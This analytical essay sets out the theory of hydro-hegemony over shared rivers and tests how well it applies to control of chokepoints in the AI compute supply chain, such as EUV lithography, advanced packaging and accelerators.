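# Hydro-hegemony and compute chokepoints: does control of a shared bottleneck in AI bring stability or resistance?

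## How one state controls a shared river, and how others resist

Scholars of water politics use the theory of hydro-hegemony to explain how one state can control a river that several states share, usually without going to war, and how the weaker states respond. The controlling state, or hegemon, sets the terms on which everyone uses the water. Any state along the river is called a riparian.

Many parties also need frontier compute, the scarce computing capacity used to train and run the most capable AI models. Parts of its supply pass through chokepoints, stages with so few providers that one of them, or its government, can deny others access. If one party controls a bottleneck that all AI developers need, do the others accept its terms, or do they resist and build a way around it? Hydro-hegemony scholars ask much the same question about rivers. Nobody seems to have published work applying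 their theory to compute, so the comparison is untested and could well fail.

Zeitoun and Warner first stated the theory in full in *Hydro-hegemony* (2006). Both belonged to the London Water Research Group, a circle of students and colleagues around the water scholar Tony Allan. *Power plus Tony Allan’s contributions to understanding transboundary water arrangements* (Zeitoun, Cascão and colleagues, 2022) credits Allan with making power central to the subject. When *Hydro-hegemony* appeared, two rival views dominated the field. According to *Transboundary ‘hydro-hegemony’* (Warner, Mirumachi and colleagues, 2017), writers had been warning of "water wars" since the 1980s, and a more optimistic school answered in the 1990s by pointing to thousands of water treaties. Zeitoun and Warner thought both sides were missing a large class of quiet conflicts, in which the weaker state keeps the peace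 mainly because it would lose. They borrowed a scale that grades water events from +7, two nations voluntarily becoming one, down to −7, a formal declaration of war, and argued that even a −1 or a −2, an exchange of hostile words, is a conflict.

Being upstream or near the water does not decide who gets it. Turkey sits upstream on the Tigris and the Euphrates and has dammed both. Ethiopia sits upstream on the Nile but had not managed anything comparable when Zeitoun and Warner wrote, and Palestinians in the West Bank lived beside the Jordan but could not pump from it. Zeitoun and Warner attribute the difference to power, and quote a slogan from Warner's earlier work, "upstreamers use water to get more power, downstreamers use power to get more water".

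### Leading and dominating

The word "hegemon" comes from a Greek verb meaning "to lead". Strictly, Zeitoun and Warner define hegemony as leadership based on authority, and dominance as leadership based on coercion. In practice, they treat leadership and dominance as two ends of one scale, with most rivers somewhere in between, and later writers have mostly done the same.

When a hegemon leans toward leadership, the weaker states gain too. They get order, a steadier flow and easier dealings with one another, and they may benefit from dams and river management that the hegemon pays for. A hegemon that leans toward domination gains at their expense, and the gap between strong and weak keeps growing. Zeitoun and Warner placed Turkey on the Tigris and Euphrates, Israel on the Jordan and Egypt on the Nile nearer to domination, and South Africa on the Orange River nearer to leadership. They say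 that which way a hegemon leans depends mostly on politics outside the water sector.

Zeitoun and Warner built the framework on a narrow sample of three Middle Eastern and North African basins where one side was much stronger and competition was already bitter. Ten years later, Warner and colleagues admitted that the evidence on positive cases was still very thin, because critical scholars tend to study hegemony where it has gone wrong. The literature therefore offers evidence of how a hegemon dominates, but little evidence of how often hegemons do so. The labels are also sensitive. At a session the London group ran in Stockholm in 2006, both the side the scholars called hegemonic and the side they called non-hegemonic were unhappy with the description.

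### Getting others to comply

States rarely use force to make a neighbour give up water. To explain what they use instead, Zeitoun and Warner drew on the political theorist Steven Lukes, who distinguished three dimensions of power in 1974.

The first of Lukes's three dimensions of power is visible material power, which includes armies, money, engineering skill and powerful allies. A state that has it can build a dam and defend it. The second is control of the rules and the agenda, which water scholars call bargaining power. It determines what the parties negotiate about and what they never discuss. Weak states do best in this dimension because they can use strength in one field to bargain in another where they are weak, a tactic called issue linkage. Syria could not stop Turkey's Ilisu Dam on the Tigris by itself, but it benefited around 2001 when environmental and Kurdish rights campaigners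 targeted the dam's financing. The third is ideational power, in which one party shapes what another wants or considers normal, so that no dispute arises.

Lukes describes what power is made of. For how it produces obedience, Zeitoun and Warner borrow a list from the political scientist Ian Lustick, who sets out four mechanisms:

- **Coercive.** The weaker party complies because of force or the threat of it. Fighting between Syria and Israel in 1951 and 1965 permanently stopped water projects on the upper Jordan.
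- **Utilitarian.** It complies because it gets something in return, such as trade, electricity, diplomatic recognition or protection.
- **Normative.** It complies because it believes that it should. Treaties work partly in this way, since a state that has signed one usually feels some duty to keep it.
- **Ideological.** It complies because the existing arrangement looks like common sense, and refusing would seem mad or even criminal.

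Lustick ranks them in that order, from least to most efficient. A threat needs soldiers behind it and a bribe needs fresh money every year, but a belief needs little upkeep once people hold it. One tactic of the fourth kind is securitisation, in which a government declares a matter one of national security, so that criticism starts to look like treason. Zeitoun and Warner's example is Israel's threat in 2002 to attack Lebanon over a pumping project at the Wazzani springs. They regard the project as minor and argue that the alarm drew the Israeli public's attention away from much more serious water management problems.

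The fourth mechanism is also the hardest to check. A government that complies because it can imagine no alternative behaves exactly like one that has considered the matter and agrees, or one that is waiting for a chance to resist. Much of the later research on resistance is an attempt to distinguish these cases.

### Capture, containment and integration

A hegemon applies these mechanisms through three broad strategies. The most direct is resource capture, in which the hegemon takes the resource unilaterally by annexing land, drilling wells deeper than its neighbour can afford, or building a dam. The standard example is Turkey's programme of dams in its south-east, known as GAP. Turgul and Warner (2025), in *Multilevel Hydropolitics in the Euphrates–Tigris River Basin*, count more than 60 Turkish dams on the Euphrates and Tigris, which Turkey built despite protests from Syria and Iraq.

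Containment takes more diplomacy. The hegemon binds its rivals to terms that favour it, preferably in a treaty. Zeitoun and Warner argue that treaties suit this purpose because they are hard to enforce against the stronger side, which often writes the text so that it preserves an existing inequality. A treaty between two states can also exclude others. The 1994 peace treaty between Israel and Jordan, for example, dealt with water but left out the Palestinians, Lebanon and Syria. The following year, the Oslo II accords set up a joint Israeli–Palestinian water committee, which the political scientist Jan Selby has called a tool more of domination than of cooperation. According to figures Zeitoun and Warner cite, Israel continued to control 90% of the water the two sides share.

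A hegemon using integration wins rivals over by sharing benefits. This strategy suits rivers well because they also provide electricity, irrigation and trade, which a hegemon can divide more evenly than the water itself. Zeitoun and Warner associate integration with the leadership end of the scale, but they caution in a footnote that power shapes the division of benefits just as it shapes the division of water. One state can therefore still take a very large share even when the total benefits grow.

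These strategies leave control of the river in one of three conditions. Control can be shared, which Zeitoun and Warner expect to be the most stable if all the states along the river consider the agreement good. The hegemon can consolidate control and shut down competition. Or control can be contested, which makes violence likely, especially if a weaker state has been gaining strength and the two sides are now roughly equal. They point to the years from 1948 to 1967, when Israel grew much stronger relative to Syria and Jordan and the clashes over water took place. Israel then consolidated its control by capturing the Golan Heights and the West Bank in 1967.

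Consolidated control matters most to the question of stability or resistance because it looks calm from outside. Zeitoun and Warner describe the period since 1967 on the Jordan as "contained instability". If they are right, an observer can infer very little from the weaker parties' long silence about whether they have accepted the terms.

Part of the hegemon's advantage is that it has more options than other states. Zeitoun and Warner stress the role of money. A government that depends on international lenders has to follow their rules, and lenders tend to avoid projects that would upset a powerful neighbour. To build without these lenders, a state must be fairly rich, have allies outside the usual donor system, or be willing to empty its treasury, as Turkey did for GAP. International law does little to reduce this imbalance. The 1997 UN convention on shared watercourses sets a standard of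 "equitable and reasonable" use, but no authority can make states that share a river comply.

### Three pillars or four

Zeitoun and Warner's 2006 paper describes hydro-hegemony as resting on three pillars of power: riparian position (where a state sits on the river), power in all three of Lukes's dimensions, and exploitation potential (the technical and physical capacity to use the water). Many summaries mistakenly credit the paper with four. Zeitoun and Warner adapted the pillars from a "power ratio" that Thomas Naff and Ruth Matson proposed in 1984. Menga (2016), in *Reconceptualizing hegemony*, confirms the count of three and describes the second pillar as the innovative one.

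The version with four pillars is usually traced to a book chapter, Cascão and Zeitoun (2010), in *Power, hegemony and critical hydropolitics*. The student blog post *Hydropolitics in action* (2020), for instance, cites the chapter for this list:

| Pillar | What it covers on a river |
|---|---|
| Geographical position | Whether a state is upstream or downstream |
| Material power | Economic, military and technological strength, and international support |
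| Bargaining power | Control of the rules and the agenda |
| Ideational power | Control of what seems normal or legitimate |

In effect, the newer list splits the single pillar of power into its three dimensions and no longer treats exploitation potential as a separate pillar. Most of exploitation potential now seems to fall under material power. The newer list has spread so widely that University of Nebraska Omaha's *Distance Learning Module 20* defines hydro-hegemony itself as these four kinds of power. That definition loses the distinction between the pillars, which are what a state has to work with, and hegemony, which the state may or may not achieve with them.

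The four-part version is still more useful for comparing cases. It separates position from wealth, and with it analysts examine separately the parts of power that are easiest to overlook. For example, a downstream state with good lawyers and a respected cause may have two of the four parts.

### How weaker states resist

The 2006 paper discussed resistance only briefly. It listed tactics a weaker state might try, including appeals to international law, delay, issue linkage and new sources of funding. It also cited the international relations scholar Robert Keohane, who warned that weaker states may hedge if they find no partner for a more cooperative arrangement. They may rely less on the hegemon's system and perhaps set up arrangements of their own. Zeitoun and Warner already saw small versions of this, such as Palestinian villagers collecting rainwater on their roofs. Rooftop tanks give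 households a backup supply without challenging Israel's control of the Jordan.

A decade later, *Transboundary water interaction III* (Zeitoun, Cascão and colleagues, 2016) gave a fuller account, which begins by distinguishing resistance from counter-hegemony. A state that resists seeks a better position under the existing terms, such as a larger share of the water. Counter-hegemony is action that could change the terms themselves, meaning who decides, by what rules, and what counts as a fair claim. The distinction depends on what an action could bring about, so building the same dam might count as either.

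They then sort the means into three groups. Coercive mechanisms use force or pressure, which can mean sabotaging a dam, building one, or threatening to do either. Leverage mechanisms increase a state's influence under the existing rules. The state might form an alliance, launch a diplomatic initiative, invoke international law or find a lender that the hegemon cannot pressure. They call the third group "transformative" in most of the text and "liberating" in the abstract and the summary table. These mechanisms challenge the legitimacy of the arrangement. A government might promote a redistribution of water that everyone had thought impossible, or reframe a dispute about volumes of water as one about livelihoods, which suggests different solutions.

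To explain how an order falls, the paper draws on readings of Antonio Gramsci, the Italian Marxist whose prison notebooks are the source of most modern thinking on hegemony. Disillusionment comes first, followed by a challenge and then a struggle as the order's defenders push back. A new order emerges once the defenders have made enough compromises. Gramsci distinguished a "war of movement", or direct confrontation, from a "war of position", the slow work of undermining consent. Zeitoun and colleagues suspect that challenges to a river hegemon usually start with a war of position, in which a state goes along with the hegemon while it prepares.

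Outward behaviour is therefore a poor guide to whether a party accepts an arrangement. Zeitoun and colleagues open their discussion with an Ethiopian proverb about this: "When the great lord passes, the wise peasant bows deeply, and silently farts." Cascão calls such compliance "apparent consent". It can conceal what she calls "veiled contest", in which a party outwardly accepts an arrangement while preparing to challenge it.

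A state can also protest an arrangement publicly while doing little to change it. Lebanon has denounced Israel's share of the Jordan's waters for decades, and in 2002 it built the Wazzani pumping station despite Israeli threats. Yet it draws very little water from the river and has done little else to change the division, so Zeitoun and colleagues read its position as veiled consent. In effect, they advise giving much more weight to what a government builds and pays for than to what it announces. This is good advice, but it leaves a lot of room for interpretation. Without independent evidence of what a state is doing, an analyst can treat silence as hidden resistance or protest as hidden consent, and almost any behaviour will fit the theory.

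The same paper divides outsiders' options for dealing with an unequal arrangement into influencing power and challenging it. Outsiders can try to influence power by finding projects that serve the hegemon's interests as well as everyone else's, appealing to its better nature, or naming and shaming it. They can challenge power by trying to narrow the gap, either by training the weaker side's negotiators and engineers ("levelling the players") or by strengthening rules that bind both sides ("levelling the playing field"). Zeitoun and colleagues are fairly critical of the first approach because, in their view, a win–win project secures compliance without reducing the imbalance.

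That is in tension with the 2006 paper, which treated sharing benefits as the mark of good leadership and the most likely route to stable relations. Both claims could be true, because a deal can keep the peace by making everyone better off while also making it harder for anyone to reopen the question of who decides.

### Seven weaker parties compared

Zeitoun and colleagues applied their scheme to six river systems over roughly 1990 to 2015, counting Lebanon and the Palestinians separately on the Jordan. They rated each weaker party's use of ten tactics (four coercive, three leverage and three liberating) as none, mild, medium or significant. They also rated how lopsided power was in 2015. The table below gives that power rating and the tactics each weaker party used significantly.

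| River | Weaker party | Power gap | Tactics in significant use | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jordan | Lebanon | High | Threat of force, construction, alternative discourse | Static |
| Jordan and aquifers | Palestinians | Extreme | Threat of force, alternative agenda | Static |
| Tigris and Euphrates | Iraq and Syria | High | None | Static |
| Ganges | Nepal | Extreme | None | Static |
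| Mekong | Cambodia | Extreme | Strategic collaboration | Perhaps shifting |
| Amu Darya | Tajikistan | High | Construction, strategic collaboration, alternative agenda, funds, alternative discourse, alternative knowledge | Under challenge |
| Nile | Ethiopia | Moderate | The same six as Tajikistan, plus alternative arrangements | Under challenge |

No party in the table used military force or offered the hegemon money. Threats achieved little for the weaker parties. Lebanon and the Palestinians threatened most, and neither is making progress. The two parties that were changing their situation each used six or seven tactics at once, drawn from all three groups.

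Zeitoun and colleagues conclude that arrangements change most where the power gap is smaller and the weaker state is upstream. Their table only partly supports this. Tajikistan faced a "high" gap, the same rating as Lebanon, Iraq and Syria, yet it still mounted a serious challenge. Lebanon and Nepal are both upstream of their hegemons and made no progress. Money does distinguish Tajikistan and Ethiopia from the others. They are the only two that score above "mild" for mobilising funds, and a state that can pay for its own dam no longer needs the hegemon's approval to build it.

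Seven cases are weak evidence, and the people who designed the scheme also scored the cases. The direction of cause is also uncertain. A state may use more tactics because the hegemon is already weakening, and Zeitoun and colleagues note that the break-up of the Soviet Union and turmoil inside Egypt helped the two challengers. They also say that most of the actions they describe were probably opportunistic rather than part of a deliberate strategy, and that finding out what governments intended would take research they had not done.

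*The weakness of the strong* (2018) argues that powerful states have structural weaknesses, which help weaker states get better results than the usual measures of power would suggest. If so, a rating of "high" or "extreme" can overstate what a hegemon is able to do.

### Two predictions about order

Scholars of international relations have two different accounts of how a dominant power affects stability. The first is hegemonic stability theory. Menga takes its two central propositions from Keohane's 1984 book *After Hegemony*. They are that a single dominant power typically creates order in world politics, and that keeping this order requires the dominance to continue. The usual examples are Britain in the nineteenth century and the United States after the Second World War. The hegemon writes the rules, bears much of the cost and protects the system, and other states go along because they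 benefit from predictability.

The second account is Gramsci's, which Robert Cox later extended from domestic to world politics. In it, a dominant group rules through both force and consent, but relies mainly on consent. Cox held that dominance by a powerful state may be necessary for hegemony but is not enough, because the weaker parties also have to see the arrangement as right and proper. Menga writes that hegemony ends when they no longer see it that way, even if the strong state has lost no power. That state may continue to dominate by force, but others can now topple it.

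Much of the time these accounts agree. A strong hegemon whose neighbours accept its terms should enjoy a quiet river on either view. They part in two situations:

1. **The hegemon is strong but consent has gone.** Hegemonic stability theory gives no reason to expect trouble while the hegemon stays dominant. On the Gramscian view the weaker parties should already be looking for alternatives, perhaps out of sight.
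2. **The hegemon is declining but others still like the arrangement.** On the strict version of hegemonic stability theory, order should fray. On the Gramscian view it can last.

Some scholars of hegemonic stability have moved toward the Gramscian answer on the second situation. *Inclusive development and multilevel transboundary water governance* (Hayat, 2020) reports the argument that a hegemon's institutions need not collapse when it weakens, because they benefited everyone and have come to function independently of it. Warner and colleagues say something similar, citing Keohane. The main disagreement is over the first situation, which is also the one that a party controlling a chokepoint would most want to understand.

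Research on rivers has not settled whether control brings stability or resistance, partly because hegemonic stability theory gives unclear answers at the scale of a single basin. Two scholars who drew on the theory in 1993 reached nearly opposite conclusions. Frederick Frey concluded that a river is least stable when the strongest state is downstream and short of water, since it must compete with upstream neighbours who can cut the flow. Miriam Lowi concluded that cooperation is most likely in that same situation, because a downstream hegemon needs something from the others, whereas an upstream one has no reason to bargain. Zeitoun and Warner objected to Frey that Egypt, downstream and dominant, had stable relations on the Nile, which was a fair point in 2006. Lowi's rule has exceptions as well. The United States is upstream of Mexico on the Colorado and far stronger, yet it signed an agreement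 on the river's salinity and paid the high cost of removing the salt.

The Gramscian account has the opposite weakness, because it can be made to fit too many outcomes. Its supporters can say that consent was only apparent if the weaker states rebel, and real if they stay quiet. The account can be tested only by looking for signs of lost consent before a rebellion, in what the weaker parties fund, what they start building and whom they ally with.

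### From scores to questions

Scholars have drawn charts that score each state on each pillar, with a column for each pillar and the state's score as its height. Such scores could be used to test whether the leader's margin predicts the outcome. Menga objects that the charts suggest a state whose columns all reach halfway has "half-hegemony", a term he does not think describes anything. He adds that a given form of power matters more on some rivers than on others, which columns of a fixed width cannot show.

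Menga's alternative is a circle with hegemony in the middle, surrounded by the material, bargaining and ideational power that together produce it. Geographical position is now part of material power, because an upstream state that cannot afford a dam gains little from its location. Menga grants that the redesign may look cosmetic. His practical advice is more useful than the diagram. He recommends observing which forms of power each party actually uses and trying to work out why.

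The objection to "half-hegemony" is probably too strict, because control does seem to come in degrees. Warner and colleagues, a group that includes both Menga and Zeitoun, discuss research that finds Turkey's control of its rivers is less than a "perfect" hegemony because others have contested it throughout. But they also accept Menga's larger point that adding up quantities of power may matter less than understanding how people come to accept an imbalance. Treating position as part of material power also obscures how chokepoints work, since a small firm in the right place may be able to stop a much richer one. So there is a good case for keeping four pillars without scoring them.

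Zeitoun and Warner suggested in 2006 applying the framework to multinational corporations, and researchers have since used it to study the handful of traders that dominate world agriculture. The same questions apply to any resource. Who holds each of the four pillars, and does anyone hold all of them? Did the controlling party capture the resource, contain its rivals or win them over with shared benefits? What did the others say, build and pay for in response? Did control end up shared, consolidated or contested, and did the weaker parties gain a fallback?

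## Whether compute can be treated as a shared river

Like river water, compute passes through several hands before it reaches the people who need it. The chain starts with the machines that print circuits onto silicon. The most advanced circuits need extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes machines that print with it. Manufacturers such as TSMC in Taiwan use these machines to make processors that other companies have designed. Nvidia is the leading designer of AI accelerators, the chips that do most of the arithmetic in training and running a model. Each accelerator needs high-bandwidth memory, which is stacks of fast memory chips placed beside the processor. A step called advanced packaging joins the memory and processor into one part. Cloud companies install the finished chips in data centres and rent them out. Developers, near the end of the chain, use this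 capacity to train models and then sell access to them.

### How concentrated each stage is

Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measured the stages on one scale, the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), which is the sum of the squares of each supplier's percentage market share. A monopoly scores 10,000 and four equal firms score 2,500. US competition authorities use the index to judge mergers and treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated. The values below are as of July 2026, though most of the market data behind them date from 2025.

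| Stage | Leading share | HHI |
|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography machines | ASML, 100% | about 10,000 |
| Leading-edge chip fabrication | Taiwan, 92% | no figure |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC, 90% | 8,100 |
| High-bandwidth memory | Top firm, about 57% | 4,174 |
| Chip-design software | Top three firms, 74% | 2,030 |
| AI accelerators | Nvidia, about 86% | no figure |
| Cloud services | Top three firms, 63% | 1,410 |
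| Use of frontier models | Top firm, 19% | about 1,150 |

Concentration rises toward the start of the supply chain. The market for models is about as concentrated as one with nine equal firms, while packaging is close to a monopoly. Some of the raw materials used in chips are just as concentrated as packaging. China produces about 99% of the world's primary gallium, which gives that market an index score of 9,804, and it processes 90% of rare earths. No firm dominates electricity, so the index does not capture the constraint there, which is the wait for a grid connection. A new power plant in the United States typically waits about five years, up from under two years in 2008.

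The rise is uneven, and part of it may come from how Akimitsu measured it. The mineral scores compare countries, whereas most of the chip scores compare firms. When Akimitsu scored models by the developer's country, the index for 2026 was about 5,539, higher than the score for memory firms, though it is based on only 23 models. Comparing countries at every stage might show a gentler rise. The low score for model use is based on data from OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many developers' models. Its customers have chosen a service that makes switching easy, so they probably spread their use more widely than most people do. Taiwan's 92% comes from 2021 research and may well be out of date.

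Akimitsu also explains why a chokepoint can matter even when the input is cheap. If an input accounts for a share θ of a product's cost, a 1% rise in its price raises the cost of the product by about θ%. If gallium made up a thousandth of the cost of a chip, doubling its price would raise that cost by only 0.1%. But without any gallium, the manufacturer could not make the chip. The danger is therefore losing the input altogether, just as a downstream state fears losing its water to a dam.

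*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) argues that compute is unusually governable because it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and because so few firms supply it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) explains the three properties. Outsiders can detect large training runs because they need big sites that draw a lot of power. Governments can exclude buyers through export controls and licences. Counting the operations a training run uses gives a rough measure of what the model will be able to do. The European Union's AI Act already imposes extra duties for models trained on more than 10^25 operations.

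Compute is only partly excludable. Ansari points out that a government relying on export controls alone cannot check who uses a chip after the sale, spot shipments diverted through third countries, or stop a restricted buyer from renting similar chips through the cloud.

It is much easier to shut someone out of compute than out of the resources that theories of sharing usually study, such as the fisheries, groundwater and irrigation systems in the political scientist Elinor Ostrom's work. Scholars call these common-pool resources. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) gives the usual definition, which is that one party's use leaves less for the others and it is hard to keep anyone out. Compute meets the first condition, because a chip that is busy with one developer's training run is not available to another. It mostly fails the second. Water reaches a downstream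 state unless its neighbour acts to stop it, but a chip buyer receives nothing until somebody agrees to sell. Garrido-Merchán does count public computing programmes such as Europe's EuroHPC as commons, but they are shared because governments decided to share them.

### The four pillars along the chain

The four pillars of power all have counterparts in compute, although geographical position needs some stretching.

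| Pillar | In the compute chain | Who is strong in it |
|---|---|---|
| Geographical position | Place in the chain, and the country whose laws apply there | ASML, TSMC and their host governments |
| Material power | Money, factories, data centres, electricity and engineers | The largest cloud companies, the richest developers |
| Bargaining power | Export rules, licences, allocation of scarce capacity, technical standards | Governments that host a chokepoint, and Nvidia |
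| Ideational power | What buyers and governments consider a normal or legitimate way to get AI | Nvidia and the leading developers |

Position in this table means both a place in the chain and a place on the map. *Sustainability-Constrained Workload Orchestration for Sovereign AI Infrastructure* (2026) describes a census of public cloud chips that sorts countries into a "Compute North" with enough hardware to develop AI, a "Compute South" that can mostly only run it, and a "Compute Desert" with no meaningful capacity. A country well placed on this map can still be badly placed in the chain. If a foreign company owns the data centre and a foreign government licenses the chips, the host country has some say through its own laws but depends on others for every upgrade.

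Both governments and firms have bargaining power. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) lists export restrictions, investment screening and sanctions among the tools governments can use. Companies can decide who gets scarce capacity, set licence terms and change technical interfaces. Software gives some companies more power over buyers, because a buyer who switches to another chip may have to rewrite programs and retrain engineers, even when the other chip is good enough.

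The ideational pillar is the hardest to identify confidently. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026) describes a campaign by Nvidia, whose chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said that "every country needs sovereign AI". The company works with more than ten governments, including those of India, Japan and Denmark, on national AI infrastructure. A government that sees a national data centre full of Nvidia chips as the ordinary route to independence has accepted an idea of independence that makes it more reliant on Nvidia. This could be a sign of ideational power, but it could also be the result of successfully marketing a useful product, and the government may know what it is buying.

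### Where developers sit

A developer such as Anthropic or OpenAI is downstream of nearly everything in the table of stages. It cannot make an EUV machine, a memory stack or a leading-edge processor, and it may rent much of its data-centre capacity. Google is further upstream than most because it designs some of its own chips and runs a large cloud business, but it also depends on outside manufacturers. In this respect, a leading developer resembles Egypt more than Turkey. Egypt lies at the end of the Nile and has had to rely on money, allies and diplomacy. Warner's slogan about downstream states fits developers fairly well, because they use their power to get more compute.

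The resemblance has limits. Unlike Egypt, a developer has no army, but it can sometimes buy from a rival chip designer or rent from another cloud, while Egypt has only one river. Another difference is that several developers share the downstream position and bid against each other for the same chips.

A company at the top of the chain can also be closer to Ethiopia in 2006 than to Turkey. Ethiopia was upstream but had too little power of other kinds to use its position. ASML has a complete monopoly on its stage of the chain, but Ansari notes that American-led export restrictions cover its EUV machines, so it cannot choose its customers freely.

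Developers are upstream parties in their relationship with the people and companies that depend on their models. A business that builds its product on a developer's model has to accept the developer's prices, rules and decisions about whom to serve. Developers can also use this position to share benefits. OpenAI, for example, is building data centres in Norway and the United Arab Emirates with local partners, and it has promised Norwegian start-ups and researchers priority access to some of the capacity. A developer's power over its customers depends on how easily they can leave. The low concentration score for model use suggests that many can, though customers who need the most capable model have far fewer choices than those who need only an adequate one.

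### Where the comparison breaks down

Zeitoun and Warner call a state's position on a river perhaps the most static of its advantages, one it is unlikely to lose unless somebody conquers its territory. Positions in a supply chain exist because somebody built them, so others can build new ones. Akimitsu's comparison of mines with refineries is good evidence for this. For every mineral with reported reserves, concentration is lowest in the ground and highest at the refinery. Most of the world's cobalt comes from the Democratic Republic of the Congo, but China refines 79% of it. Gallium has no deposits of its own, and producers recover it as a by-product of making aluminium. Countries can also lose such positions. Gallium's concentration score rose from 9,401 in 2020 to 9,804 in 2025 as the last producers outside China stopped. Because these changes are slow, a buyer has to treat most chokepoints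 as fixed over a year or two, but should not do so over a decade or two.

A second difference is that chips already delivered keep working after a government bans exports, whereas fields downstream start to dry out within a season if an upstream state closes its dam. The export ban takes effect gradually, as hardware ages and others move ahead. Ansari reports that the compute used to train frontier models has doubled about every six months. If that continued, a developer with a fixed stock of chips would need sixteen times as much compute after two years to keep pace with the largest training runs. More efficient algorithms would reduce the shortfall by getting more out of old hardware.

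Other parts of the chain behave much more like a river. A provider can cut off rented cloud capacity overnight, and a developer can do the same with access to a model that runs on its servers. But a customer who has downloaded an open-weight model has a stock that nobody can easily take back. Chips could come to resemble a flow if manufacturers built in controls that let an authority limit them after delivery. Ansari judges such controls to be among the least mature proposals for governing hardware, with estimates of 18 months to four years for research and another four years for widespread adoption. By then the chip industry may no longer be concentrated enough for a few governments to impose them.

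Rivers also run in one direction, so control over the water itself mostly lies upstream. In the compute chain, suppliers at several successive points can stop production. An accelerator needs a processor, memory and packaging, and a shortage of any one of them halts output. These suppliers also depend on one another. American companies design chips that Taiwanese factories make with Dutch machines, and the industry uses minerals that China refines. China has already used its position, as Akimitsu notes. In 2023 it began to require licences for exports of gallium and germanium, and a year later it barred shipments of both to American buyers. An upstream state on a river does not face this risk, because nobody downstream can cut off its water. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* warns against talk of "supremacy" because a party that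 controls one bottleneck still depends on others elsewhere in the chain. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) uses the term "asymmetric interdependence", which seems right because every party depends on others but some could hold out much longer without them.

The total supply of compute can also grow. A river carries roughly what the rain provides, so a larger share for one state usually leaves less for another. Memory makers and packaging firms can build more factories, so a dominant party in compute could give others more without accepting less itself. This ought to make it easier to win rivals over with shared benefits. But growth is slow, and the same few suppliers control its pace. Power supply may become the next limit. American generation rose only from 4,007 terawatt-hours in 2020 to 4,430 in 2025, and a new transmission line can take four to eight years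 to build. More chips for everyone would also not settle the contest if each party wants to be ahead of the others.

Unlike a state on a river, a company is subject to a higher authority, since it has to obey its host government, honour its contracts and comply with competition law. But Akimitsu finds that competition law has the least reach where the chokepoints are tightest. American and British authorities have examined models and cloud partnerships, which are the less concentrated end of the chain. The most concentrated parts are mostly in foreign jurisdictions or under state control, and governments have to respond to them with export controls or subsidies. The law therefore constrains developers and cloud companies, but it offers much less protection to a developer that wants fair treatment from a foreign supplier.

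Compute also has no agreed principle of fair shares. Weak states on a river can at least cite the 1997 UN convention, even though nobody can enforce it. Zeitoun and Warner mention that Egypt launched its Toshka desert irrigation project that same year, arguably against the spirit of the convention. Legal principles can still help in a negotiation. Marwa Daoudy, in a 2008 article listed in the Geneva Water Hub's *Bibliography: Hydro-hegemony*, concluded that the principles of water law tend to make downstream states' claims more legitimate. Compute has no comparable convention. Ansari reviews proposals for an international AI agency and for a chip agreement modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, all of them still concepts or in early negotiation. They are meant to check and limit dangerous uses, and as Ansari describes them, none would give a country or company that had lost access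 any claim to a share.

### Whether a company can be a hegemon

Hydro-hegemony began as a theory about states, and critics have long complained about that. The geographer Kathryn Furlong accused water scholars of falling into the "territorial trap", meaning that they assume a state fully controls everything inside fixed borders, keep domestic politics separate from foreign politics, and treat society as something the state contains. Selby argued more narrowly that Zeitoun and Warner conceive of hydro-hegemony "exclusively" as a relation between states. That word is too strong, because Zeitoun and Warner also suggested studying multinational corporations. But the criticism fits their analysis better than their proposals, since governments or would-be governments are the contestants in all three basins they analysed in detail.

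The London group has conceded part of this. Warner and colleagues accept that the theory started out close to Realism, the school of international relations that focuses on states and their power. They argue that later research has moved well beyond it. States are still the main actors in this research, but they are no longer the only ones or even unified ones. Studies of the Ilisu Dam, for instance, treated construction firms, banks and activists as actors too. Warner and colleagues also discuss the West Bank, where a 2002 law defined water as a public good. The Palestinian Authority still tried out prepaid water meters, in line with the idea, common among international lenders, that water is an economic good. The meters made supply steadier for some people and less secure for the most vulnerable. Palestinians were therefore subject both to Israeli control of the water and to an idea that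 no state on the river controlled. Menga, in *Transboundary water politics as processes*, is more cautious and maintains that the state is still the key actor on shared rivers.

The grain trade is a closer precedent for compute. Tony Allan coined the term "virtual water" for the water used to produce a good, which in effect travels with the exported good. In 2012 Suvi Sojamo, Allan and others combined this idea with hydro-hegemony. As Warner and colleagues summarise the work, five trading companies (Archer Daniels Midland, Bunge, Cargill, Louis Dreyfus and Glencore) controlled 80% of global agricultural trade, and with it the virtual water in the crops. National governments actively supported these companies.

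Estimates of that share vary widely. *Investigating Food and Agribusiness Corporations* (Sojamo and Larson, 2012) cites a range of up to 70–90% of international trade in staple foods for the first four companies alone. A briefing for the European Parliament (2024) repeats 70–90% for grain but gives only about 50–60% for cereals, oilseeds and protein crops together, and attributes the uncertainty to uneven reporting rules, especially for private companies. ETC Group (2025), a campaigning research organisation, puts five firms at 70–80% of traded grains and oilseeds, with the Chinese state company COFCO in Glencore's place. Traders also control a much smaller share of water than of trade. Sojamo and Larson note that only about 15% of farm output crosses a border, so even 80% of the trade would be about 12% of what the world grows. The companies presumably have more influence than that on prices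 and farm policy.

Sojamo and Larson interviewed twelve people inside and around the industry about what kinds of power such firms have. They distinguish lobbying and political finance, a strong position in markets and supply chains, and the ability to frame a debate. These overlap a lot with the pillars that scholars use for states. The traders denied having much power over water. Cargill and Bunge said that water use on farms was a matter for governments, while both funded farm lobbies in Washington. Nestlé, a famous brand, faced boycotts and pressure from shareholders, and it responded with water programmes and public commitments. A senior person at Nestlé said that the biggest traders could ignore its demands for sustainable palm oil because they could sell to Asian markets, where fewer people asked questions.

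The same may be true of AI, where public debate concentrates on well-known developers, while companies most people haven't heard of control the tightest chokepoints. If so, consumer pressure will restrain developers more than it restrains suppliers of memory or chip packaging.

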